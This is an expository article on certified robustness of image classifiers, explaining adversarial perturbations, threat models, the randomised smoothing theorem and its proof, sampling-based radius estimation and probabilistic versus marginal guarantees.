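# Certified robustness of randomised and purification-based classifiers against unseen perturbations

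## Perturbations, defences and three meanings of "unseen"

Certified robustness is the part of machine-learning security that deals with certificates, which are proofs that no change to an input, within a stated limit, alters the label a classifier gives it. Interest in such proofs goes back to 2013, when researchers described how a small, carefully chosen change to a photograph, often too faint to notice, could lead an otherwise accurate neural network to a wrong label. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, give two standard examples: a picture of a panda that a network labelled a gibbon after faint noise was added, and a stop sign with stickers, which people still recognise but deep learning models may not. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example and the change an adversarial perturbation.

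### Measuring a change to an image

An image classifier takes in a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Each number usually lies between 0 and 1, as in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). The classifier computes a score for every possible label and outputs the highest-scoring one. A perturbation is a second list of the same length, which the attacker adds to the image's list entry by entry.

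Three norms are commonly used to measure the size of a perturbation. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, again ignoring sign. Suppose a grey picture has four pixels, with values 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, and an attacker raises the first by 0.03 and lowers the second by 0.04. The perturbation has an ℓ1 norm of 0.07, an ℓ2 norm of 0.05 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.04. If the attacker instead changes all four pixels by 0.04, the ℓ∞ norm stays at 0.04, but the ℓ2 norm rises to 0.08 and the ℓ1 norm to 0.16. An ℓ∞ limit therefore allows the same change to every pixel as to a single one, whereas an ℓ2 limit does not.

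Image files usually store brightness in steps from 0 to 255. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that, for full-sized pictures, an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 is enough to change one value by 255 steps, ten values by 80 each, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 photograph, the same budget changes each value by less than one step.

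### What the attacker may do

An attacker with no limits could swap the panda for a photograph of a gibbon, and the classifier should then answer "gibbon". A defence therefore needs a stated perturbation set, which contains every changed version of an input that the attacker is assumed able to submit. For images, this set is usually a ball, meaning every image within a chosen distance of the original under one of the three norms. The distance is kept small so that the true label stays the same. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that small size is not always the right limit. Someone disguising malware needs the altered program to keep its harmful behaviour, but the number of altered bytes may not matter.

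The threat model consists of the perturbation set and what the attacker knows and can query. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and all its parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise designers to assume that the attacker knows the whole defence, a principle that cryptographers trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. They do allow the defender to keep secret any random numbers drawn afresh each time the defence is used. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, adopt this threat model for defences that rely on noise, in which the attacker knows the model and the clean image but not the noise the defender will draw.

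### Why tests against known attacks fell short

Most defences are empirical. Their designers run the attacks they know and report the empirical robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still labelled correctly under those attacks. This figure can overestimate the true robust accuracy but never underestimate it, because a stronger attack may cause more errors. Cohen and colleagues observe that, for a single prediction, a tester can report at most that a specific attack failed to change it. Random trials provide even weaker evidence. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, while an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

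Strong attacks search for adversarial examples. A white-box attacker computes the gradient of the classifier's error, which measures how the error responds to a slight change in each pixel value. The attacker nudges the image in the direction that raises the error, moves it back if it has left the perturbation set, and repeats, often hundreds or thousands of times. A designer can stall this search by adding a step that has no usable gradient, which makes the defence look robust even if all the adversarial examples remain.

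Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, all from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on spoiled gradients. Some cleaned the image with an operation that had no derivative. The attackers ran that operation as usual but computed the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many draws. Six of the seven defences failed completely and the other failed in part, all under the threat models their designers had chosen.

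These were adaptive attacks, meaning that they were designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Designers then began to run adaptive attacks on their own defences, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen published defences whose designers had tried this. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, cite more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

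It now seems possible to automate some adaptive attacks. In the conference version of the same benchmark, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that an ensemble of language-model agents broke 37% of the real-world defences. Tramèr and colleagues had held that nobody could automate such attacks, because each defence needs its own careful tuning.

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none exists. Empirical testing cannot show this, however many attacks fail, which is the reason for certified defences. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022) makes much the same argument, presenting certified robustness as the remedy for measurements that cover only known attacks.

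A certified defence runs a procedure on each input that either guarantees the label stays constant over the whole perturbation set or gives no guarantee. An input without a guarantee may still be safe, because most practical methods are conservative and fail to certify some safe inputs. The defender has only the image that arrives, which somebody may already have altered, so the procedure runs on that image. If the guaranteed ball around it contains the clean original, both images get the same label. That label may still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the defence both labels correctly and certifies at a given distance.

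### Randomised smoothing and purification

Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, into one that a defender can certify. The defender makes many copies of the incoming image and adds fresh Gaussian noise to every pixel value of each copy. The base classifier labels all the copies, and the defence returns the label with the most votes, or abstains when the vote is not decisive. This whole procedure is the smoothed classifier, and its main setting is the noise level σ, the standard deviation of the noise. A small adversarial change barely alters the overall mix of noisy copies, so it cannot move the vote far. Cohen and colleagues write that the noise can "drown out" the perturbation. A more lopsided vote gives a larger certified radius, which is the distance within which the label provably stays the same.

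The argument assumes nothing about the inner workings of the base classifier, so smoothing could certify models that other methods could not handle. Rival methods typically trace the effect of a perturbation through a network layer by layer, which takes far more computation as networks grow. In 2019 smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had made work on full-resolution ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on it at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and 37% at a radius of 1.0. Their procedure was slow because it classified up to 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, cite a time of about 110 seconds per image on a single graphics card of the period.

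In purification, the defender places a generative model, called a purifier, in front of the classifier. The purifier turns each incoming image into a similar one that looks like untampered data, and the classifier receives only this cleaned image. Many recent purifiers are diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise in small steps. The defender adds enough noise to swamp the perturbation, and the model then removes both. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) notes that purification can protect an existing classifier without retraining it, which is much of its appeal. A purifier alone gives no guarantee of robustness, and according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), later tests found that early work had overestimated the robustness gained from diffusion models.

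Randomised smoothing and purification are easy to confuse because both can add random noise. Smoothing's guarantee comes from counting votes over many noisy copies of an input and applying a theorem about what the count implies. A purifier that cleans an image once before classification uses neither the vote count nor the theorem, so it does not provide this guarantee. The two methods can be combined by making the purifier the first stage of the base classifier, which is called denoised smoothing.

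### Three meanings of "unseen"

Papers on both kinds of defence report results against "unseen" attacks or threats, but they use the word for three different situations. To tell these apart, suppose a smoothed classifier correctly labels a 224 by 224 pixel photograph of a chow chow, a breed of dog, with a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.0.

An attack may be unseen because its algorithm is new, even if the images it produces stay inside the stated perturbation set. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses the word in this sense. Its detector was trained on adversarial images from two attack algorithms and tested on four others, with accuracies between 93.5% and 97.5%. For an empirical defence, such results are evidence only about the four algorithms tested. A certificate applies whatever the algorithm, because it covers any perturbation within the radius, "no matter its source", as Park and colleagues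 put it. If a new attack moves the chow chow photograph by an ℓ2 distance of less than 1.0, the label stays the same, apart from the small chance that sampling error made the certificate invalid.

"Unseen" can also describe a type of perturbation outside the set the designer had in mind. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built attacks that optimise simulated fog, snow, striped noise patterns and JPEG compression errors to mislead a classifier, and added an elastic warp and an ℓ1 attack. They tested these attacks on models trained on other kinds of adversarial examples. A score of 100 on their scale roughly matches the accuracy of a model trained against the attack being tested. A model trained on the largest ℓ∞ perturbations scored 88.1 against ℓ∞ attacks and averaged 31.8 against the six unfamiliar ones. A model trained on much smaller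 ℓ∞ perturbations scored 72.1 against ℓ∞ attacks and averaged 42.3 against the unfamiliar ones. Beyond some point, then, training on larger ℓ∞ perturbations improved robustness to ℓ∞ attacks but reduced average robustness to the others.

Papers use this second sense loosely. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) credits the 2019 work with the term "unforeseen attack" and notes that others apply it to any attack absent from training, whether or not it is stronger. In *AMRM-Pure* (2026), the "unseen threats" are ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks on purifiers tuned for ℓ∞, which differ from ℓ∞ attacks far less than fog does. An increase in perturbation size can also matter. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes most defences as tied to one predefined threat and performing significantly worse beyond it.

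For the chow chow, suppose the attacker adds a thin fog that lightens every value in the picture by 0.1. The ℓ2 distance from the original is then about 39, so a certificate with radius 1.0 doesn't establish whether the label will change. The fog would have to be fainter than a single brightness step to fall inside the certified ball, where the guarantee holds for any kind of change. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that certificates stated in ℓp norms are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts either. An attack that succeeds outside the certified ball does not refute the certificate. Carlini and colleagues (2019) give similar guidance for defences in general, that an attack outside the stated threat model can show that a defence is of limited use but does not count as a break.

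Finally, the input itself may be new, a photograph in neither the training data nor the test data. The chow chow's certificate does not apply to a picture of another dog. The defender has to draw new noise and count new votes, which may give a larger radius, a smaller one or an abstention. The theorem behind smoothing does not require the new picture to resemble the old ones, so any new certificate is as valid as the first. How often new inputs receive a certificate has to be measured, and certified accuracy on a test set measures this only for similar inputs.

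Because the repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a substitute that takes less, which they tune on a sample of inputs held out from the classifier's training. Their guarantee for "unseen deployment inputs" is marginal, meaning that it limits the average failure rate over inputs from the same population. The chow chow's certificate is pointwise, meaning that it applies only to that photograph.

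## The certified radius of a smoothed classifier

In the exact definition of the smoothed classifier g, the base classifier f votes on every possible noisy copy of an image x, not just on a sample:

g(x) = the label c for which the probability that f(x + ε) = c is highest, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The last expression is standard notation for independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and noise level σ, where σ is the same for every input. Nobody can compute g exactly when f is a neural network, because there are infinitely many noisy copies to label. Cohen and colleagues therefore proved a theorem about g that assumes its probabilities are known, and then gave a procedure that estimates them by sampling.

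### The theorem

Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy of x its most frequent label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same label for every input whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below t. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) is 3.09.

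For the chow chow photograph with σ = 0.5, if f labels 80% of the noisy copies "chow chow" and 15% "Pomeranian", the formula gives R = 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.04), or about 0.47.

Most papers use a simpler version. All the other labels together have probability 1 − pA, so the runner-up cannot have more than that. Putting 1 − pA in place of pB gives

R = σΦ⁻¹(pA)

For the chow chow this is 0.5 × 0.84, or 0.42. The two versions agree when a single rival gets all the remaining votes. The simpler version gives a radius only when pA is above one half.

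The radius grows with σ and pA, and it grows without bound as pA approaches 1. However, pA equals 1 only if f gives the same label to almost every possible input, including pure noise. The theorem holds even if the base classifier is itself randomised. It also holds if the defender replaces pA with a lower bound and pB with an upper bound, and the estimation procedure relies on this.

### Why the radius holds

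The proof is easiest to follow with two labels, A and B. Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation δ with ℓ2 norm r to an image x. Noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and noisy copies of the altered image form a cloud of the same shape centred on x + δ. The defender knows that f gives label A to a share pA of the first cloud. g still labels the altered image A if f gives A to more than half of the second cloud.

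The defender knows nothing else about f, so the proof has to allow for the worst base classifier that fits this fact. That classifier gives A to a share pA of the first cloud and to as little as possible of the second. To construct it, compare how densely the two clouds cover any point z. The density of the second cloud divided by that of the first is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − r²/(2σ²) )

where δ·(z − x) is the dot product of the two vectors. The ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. Points on the far side of x from the attacker's target have a low ratio, so they add much to A's share of the first cloud and little to its share of the second. The worst classifier gives label A to the points with the lowest ratio first and stops when their share of the first cloud reaches pA. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933, for a problem in statistical testing, that no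 other choice does better, and Cohen and colleagues adapt their lemma.

The worst classifier therefore divides the space of images into two half-spaces with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and labels one side A and the other B. Along any single direction the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so a share pA of the first cloud falls on the A side when the boundary is a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x.

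The attacker's move carries the centre of the cloud a distance r towards the boundary. The remaining distance is σΦ⁻¹(pA) − r, and A's share of the votes falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ )

This share is above one half exactly when r is less than the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, for instance, the boundary is 0.64 from x. A perturbation of norm 0.3 can reduce A's share from 90% to no less than 75%, and reducing it to 50% takes a norm of at least 0.64.

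With more than two labels, the proof adds a second half-space for the runner-up at the far end of the cloud. The runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). Setting this bound equal to the top label's lowest possible share and solving for r gives the general formula.

The number of pixels does not appear in the result, because only the noise along the direction of δ matters. The total noise is much larger than the radius. On a 224 by 224 colour photograph, noise with σ = 0.5 typically has an ℓ2 norm of about 194, but almost none of it points in the attacker's direction. The smoothed classifier can resist only perturbations comparable in size to the small part that does.

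### A tight bound that is loose for most networks

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula cannot be improved without further information about f. For any perturbation with a norm above R, some base classifier, such as the half-space classifier from the proof, has the same pA and pB but makes g change its label. So if the defender knows only these two probabilities, the choice of Gaussian noise limits the certifiable set of perturbations to the ℓ2 ball of radius R.

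If the base classifier divides the images with a single flat boundary, smoothing leaves its labels unchanged and R is the exact distance to the boundary. Real networks have curved and broken boundaries, so the true robust distance can be much larger than R.

Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the input is a single number and σ = 1. Suppose f answers B for inputs between −0.613 and 0.613 and A everywhere else. At the input 0, the noisy input falls outside this interval 54% of the time, so g answers A with a certified radius of only 0.1. Moving the input in either direction raises that percentage, so g answers A for every number and its true robust distance is infinite.

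They also measured the gap on an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. For each image that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly with a certified radius R, they ran a gradient-based attack on the classifier with a budget larger than R. The attack succeeded on 17% of the images at a distance of 1.5R and on 53% at 2R. The certified radius is therefore within a factor of two of the true radius for about half of the images. The experiment is inconclusive for the rest, since a stronger attack might have succeeded.

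A defender who knew more about f could certify a larger radius. The half-space classifier switches abruptly from full confidence in A to full confidence in B, but many networks change their scores more gradually. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) derives a larger radius for a base classifier whose scores have a known Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much they can change per unit of distance. The gain is greatest when the vote is close and the noise is low.

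Such a limit is hard to find. The usual proven limit is the product of the limits of all the layers. For a 110-layer network trained on noisy images with σ = 0.5, this product is about ten billion, whereas a search for the steepest change near test images gave a value of only 19. The search may have missed a steeper place, so its result is an estimate and radii calculated from it are not certificates, as Delattre and colleagues acknowledge. In their test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, these estimated radii were closer than the certified ones to the robustness measured under attack, which suggests that gradual scores account for part of the looseness. However, the attack was fairly weak and did not target the smoothed classifier directly, so the measured robustness is probably too high.

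### The forerunner, PixelDP

The idea of certifying a classifier by adding noise predates this theorem. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) introduced it under the name PixelDP and obtained the first certified defence for a large ImageNet network. Differential privacy, which was designed for databases, adds randomness to a computation so that changing one record alters the probability of any result only slightly, at most by a factor e^β plus a small constant γ. PixelDP treats an image as a database and its pixels as the records.

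Their defence adds noise either to the image or after an early layer of the network, then averages the network's scores over many draws. Processing after the noise cannot weaken a differential privacy guarantee, so the later layers can have any design. Apart from the additive constant γ, a perturbation of the permitted size can lower the top label's average score by a factor of at most e^β and raise a rival's by at most the same factor. The prediction therefore cannot change if the top label's average score exceeds e^(2β) times the runner-up's, plus (1 + e^β)γ. With β = 1, this condition requires the top label's average score to be more than seven times the runner-up's.

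Cohen and colleagues restated this condition as a radius to compare it with their own. When pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, the PixelDP radius is 0.55σ, compared with 2.33σ from the newer theorem. The older bound never exceeds about 0.57σ, even for a unanimous vote, because the privacy result behind it applies only when β is at most 1. The noise and the classifier can be identical in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the proof. Differential privacy bounds every possible outcome at once, while the Neyman–Pearson argument considers only the outcome that matters. After PixelDP but before the 2019 theorem, Bai Li and co-workers used information theory to prove a guarantee that was stronger than PixelDP's but looser than the 2019 theorem's.

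### Estimating the radius from votes

In practice the defender doesn't know pA or the top label and has to estimate both from a finite number of noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues' procedure for this, CERTIFY, has four steps.

1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies, typically 100, and take the label with the most votes as the candidate.
2. Draw N fresh noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate.
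3. Compute a lower bound on pA from this count. The chance that the bound comes out above the true pA is at most the failure probability α, usually 0.001.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the candidate label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

The two batches have to be separate because a label may win a vote partly by luck, and that luck would inflate a bound computed from the same votes. If the first batch picks the wrong label, that label will very probably get less than half of the votes in the second, and the procedure will abstain. A wrong first pick therefore wastes computation but does not raise the probability of a false certificate above α.

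For the third step, Cohen and colleagues follow PixelDP in using the 1934 Clopper–Pearson bound. Suppose the candidate gets 99,000 of 100,000 votes. For any assumed value of pA, the binomial distribution gives the probability of a count at least this high. The bound is the value of pA at which that probability equals α, here 0.001. If the true value were lower, the probability of 99,000 or more votes would be less than 0.001.

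For these votes the bound is about 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, a noise level of 0.5 gives a certified radius of about 1.15. Treating the observed share of 0.99 as exact would give 1.16, so allowing for sampling error shortens the radius only slightly. The reduction is larger with fewer samples. With 990 votes out of 1,000, the share is the same but the lower bound drops to about 0.976 and the radius to 0.99. Changing α matters much less, since making it a hundred times smaller in the original example shortens the radius by less than 0.01. α is a probability over the random draws of noise for one image, not the share of images with faulty certificates.

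Simpler confidence intervals, which approximate the binomial distribution with a bell curve, are unsafe here. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) warns that they can overstate the radius when probabilities are extreme or samples are few. The clearest case is a unanimous vote, where the textbook approximation estimates zero spread from the votes and puts the lower bound at exactly 1, which would certify an infinite radius from any number of copies.

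A defender who needs only a label can use a faster procedure, PREDICT. It counts the votes for the top two labels and abstains unless tosses of a fair coin would be very unlikely to produce such an uneven split. If 100 votes fall on just two labels and α is 0.001, the winner needs at least 67. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 copies, whereas a certificate takes 110 seconds. It abstained on 12% of the images with 100 copies, on 4% with 1,000 and on 1% with 10,000. Accuracy rose only from 65% to 69%, because the smoothed classifier mislabels most of the images on which PREDICT had abstained.

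The theorem does not stop an attacker from making PREDICT abstain inside the certified radius. The certificate guarantees that the top label keeps more than half of the votes anywhere inside the radius, but near the edge its share may be barely above half. An attacker who brings the vote that close can make PREDICT abstain most of the time, even though the label of g has not changed. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a variant of the theorem could certify a smaller radius within which the top label keeps a set margin.

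### The ceiling set by the sampling budget

Even a perfect vote gives a limited radius. If all N copies get the same label, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is α^(1/N), because a label with exactly that probability would win every vote with chance α. The largest radius that anyone can certify with N copies is therefore

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

The table gives this ceiling for α = 0.001.

| Sampling budget N | Ceiling | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
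|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.35 |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the maximum certifiable radius than the one before. Cohen and colleagues estimate that certifying 4σ takes around 100,000 copies, which is the right order of magnitude. The formula gives about 218,000 for 4σ and 24 million for 5σ. This maximum does not depend on the quality of the classifier. If two papers use different budgets, the one with more copies can report larger radii and a higher average certified radius for the same network.

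Park and colleagues calculate that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with the standard 100,000 noisy copies each would take more than 1,500 hours on one 2019-model graphics card. They propose training a second network to predict the distribution of votes without sampling. A one-off calibration step then turns its predictions into radii that hold with high probability.

### Choosing the noise level

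The formula for the radius contains σ as a multiplier, so more noise gives a larger radius for the same class probabilities, but it also hides the content of the image and causes the base classifier to make more mistakes. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images at each of three noise levels with N = 100,000. The table shows the percentage of images both labelled correctly and certified at each radius. The column for radius 0 gives the ordinary accuracy of the smoothed classifier.

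| Noise level | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 lowers ordinary accuracy by 23 percentage points but makes it possible to certify radii up to 3.0. No noise level is best at every radius, so a defender has to decide in advance which size of perturbation matters. The gap between 49% and 46% at radius 0.5 amounts to only 15 of the 500 images.

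The sudden zeros are caused by the ceiling. At σ = 0.50, the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify is 1.91, so no image could reach 2.0 with any network. Still, 29% of the images met the lower bound of 99.87% on pA needed for a radius of 1.5 at this noise level. The paper's summary table lists 0.50 as the best noise level for a radius of 2.0, with a certified accuracy of 19%. This appears to be an error, since in the full results the 19% is for σ = 1.00.

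The theorem is of little use unless the base classifier also labels noisy images well. An ordinary network has not been trained on images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues, as in the earlier work on PixelDP, trained the base classifier on images with added noise at the same σ they later used for the votes. Training at a different noise level lowered certified accuracy, and too little noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

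High-resolution images tolerate more noise. Suppose a classifier works on small images with noise level σ. To use it on images with twice the width and height, the defender can average each two-by-two block of pixels before classification. Averaging halves the standard deviation of the noise, so the defender can add noise at 2σ to the large image and leave the classifier with the same task. The votes stay the same and the certified radius doubles. Cohen and colleagues use this to answer the concern that a fixed radius means less on a larger image. However, the doubling only offsets the increase in image size, because a uniform change to every pixel also has twice the ℓ2 norm when there are four times as many pixels.

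### When several labels compete

CERTIFY uses the simpler formula, which counts every vote not cast for the top label as a vote for a single runner-up. Cohen and colleagues justify this by noting that most of the remaining votes usually do go to one label. The simplification is less suitable when the noise is heavy and the votes spread over many labels. Suppose 45% of the noisy copies are labelled "chow chow", 25% "Pomeranian", 15% "Samoyed" and the remaining 15% as various other breeds. The top label has less than half of the votes, so CERTIFY abstains. If these shares were exact, the general formula would give a radius of 0.14 at σ = 0.5.

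The general formula requires a lower bound for the top label and an upper bound for every possible runner-up, all valid at once. Each bound can fail, and the chances of failure add up. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides α equally among the bounds so that the total chance of any failure stays below α. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* combines this correction with Clopper–Pearson bounds. For base classifiers that return scores instead of votes, it recommends a different kind of bound, which is narrower when the scores vary little between noisy copies.

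With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and α = 0.001, the correction allows each bound to fail only once in a million times, so the bounds have to be wide. Delattre and colleagues reduce the number of bounds by grouping the labels. They use the small first batch to choose the top label and the runner-up, and put all other labels into one group. If the group has more votes than the runner-up, they remove the label with the most votes from the group and treat it separately, repeating this until the group has no more votes than the runner-up. An upper bound on the group's total is also an upper bound on each label inside it, so one bound is enough for the whole group. They then compute the bounds from the votes in the fresh second batch. The grouping covers every label, so the radius remains valid even if a poor grouping makes it shorter.

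In the chow chow example, the method would separate "Samoyed" from the group and end with four bounds instead of 1,000. With 10,000 copies and σ = 0.5, the certified radius would be about 0.114, compared with 0.106 under the full correction. Delattre and colleagues report that their method typically needed three to five bounds on ImageNet.

They also argue that some earlier work divided α by two, as if only the top label and the runner-up mattered, and they give a numerical counterexample in which bounds computed this way fail more often than α allows. A bound on the apparent runner-up may not be enough, because the defender does not know beforehand which label is the true runner-up.

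The benefit of grouping depends on how the votes are distributed across classes. Delattre and colleagues compared three methods with 10,000 copies per image. When the noise was low and the votes lopsided, the simple formula did better than the full Bonferroni correction because it uses all of α for a single bound. Under heavy noise, the Bonferroni correction did better. Grouping came close to the better of the two in both cases and outperformed both at intermediate noise levels, with slightly larger gains on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. It needs no extra runs of the base classifier because it uses the same two batches of votes.

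## What the probability in the guarantee refers to

Researchers call three different guarantees probabilistic. A smoothing certificate covers every perturbation within its radius, and its failure probability comes only from estimating the classifier's votes by sampling. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a randomly drawn perturbation leaves the label correct. A marginal guarantee bounds a defence's average failure rate over many inputs.

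A hypothetical classifier shows how much they differ. It correctly labels the chow chow photograph and almost every picture in the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 around it, but it mislabels a pocket of pictures 0.3 away from the photograph as "lion". The pocket fills one millionth of the ball. Of the photographs the classifier will label in use, 2% have such a pocket nearby.

### Smoothing: the chance of an unlucky sample

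Suppose a defender smooths this classifier with σ = 0.5, and it labels 99% of the noisy copies of the photograph "chow chow". The certified radius is then 1.16, so the certificate covers the pocket. A picture 0.3 away keeps at least 96% of the votes for "chow chow", by the worst-case formula from the proof. The smoothed classifier therefore labels that picture correctly, even though the base classifier calls it a lion.

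The defender has to estimate the 99% from a sample, and α is the chance that the resulting lower bound is too high, not the chance that an attack succeeds. If the bound is correct, no perturbation inside the radius changes the smoothed classifier's label. If it is too high, some perturbation inside the radius may change the label every time, but there may also be none, because certificates are usually conservative.

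These chances add up over a test set. With 1,000 images and α = 0.001, the expected number of invalid certificates is at most one. If the defender draws separate noise for each image, the chance of at least one invalid certificate can be as high as 63%. One image in 1,000 changes certified accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point, but a service that certifies a million images a day has to allow for up to a thousand invalid certificates a day. A defender who wants all 1,000 certificates to hold with 99.9% probability can divide α by 1,000, which usually reduces the radius only slightly.

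A defender can also save time by drawing one set of noise patterns and using it for every test image. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, note that each certificate remains valid at the same α, but that failures on different images are no longer independent. The expected number of failures is unchanged, but one unlucky set of patterns could cause many certificates to fail at once.

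### Probabilistic robustness: random perturbations

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) defines the probabilistic robustness of a classifier at an image as the probability that the correct label still has the highest score after a perturbation drawn from a stated distribution. The paper credits this definition to Webb and colleagues (2018).

If a tester draws perturbations uniformly from the ball around the chow chow photograph, the unsmoothed classifier has a probabilistic robustness of 0.999999. But an attacker doesn't draw at random, and one who finds the pocket of misclassified inputs can fool the classifier every time, even though the score remains correct. The measure suits perturbations that nobody chooses, such as random sensor noise in a camera.

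The same difference affects training. Standard adversarial training aims to reduce the classifier's error on the worst perturbation an attack can find. Zhang and colleagues generate a batch of adversarial images for each training image and give each a weight proportional to exp(−c × loss), where the loss measures the classifier's error and c is a positive constant. With c = 1 and a batch of two images with losses of 1 and 3, the first gets 88% of the weight and the second gets 12%. The most damaging images therefore count least, which is meant to keep the classifier from concentrating on extreme cases but is the wrong emphasis for a defender who expects a determined attacker. Zhang and colleagues report that the method consistently improves probabilistic robustness.

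Smoothing starts from nearly the same quantity. If the perturbations are Gaussian with noise level σ and the top label is correct, the probabilistic robustness of the base classifier is pA. A value of 0.99 means that the base classifier mislabels one noisy copy in a hundred. The smoothing theorem turns this average into a worst-case guarantee for the smoothed classifier, but not for the base classifier.

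### Marginal guarantees: failures averaged over inputs

Zargarbashi and colleagues give up the guarantee for individual images to save computation. Their method, ProxC, replaces the long vote behind a certificate with a quick check called a proxy. The defender adds noise to the incoming image once, runs the classifier, and approves the image if the score for its label is above a threshold. The label itself still comes from a vote over 50 noisy copies.

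A false approval occurs when an attacker has changed the label and the proxy approves the image anyway. The defender chooses a tolerance, usually 5% in the experiments, and the method keeps the probability of a false approval over future images below it. This limit applies to any perturbation of the clean image up to a stated radius r.

The defender sets the threshold in advance:

1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled images that the classifier has not trained on, and try to certify each one at radius r with full randomised smoothing.
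2. Count the certified images as safe, because no perturbation of size r changes their label. Treat every other image as one that an attacker could flip.
3. Add noise once to each image and record the classifier's score. For any threshold, the scores show how many of the images in the second group the proxy would approve.
4. Add one to this number, to allow for the future image, and divide by the number of collected images plus one. Choose the lowest threshold that brings the result down to a corrected level, which is below the tolerance.

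This procedure is a form of conformal risk control, which uses a sample of past cases to limit the average error on the next one. It requires exchangeability, meaning that the collected images and the future image could swap places without changing any probabilities. Random draws from a single population meet this condition, but training images don't, because the classifier was fitted to them. If the future image is attacked, only the clean image behind it has to meet the condition.

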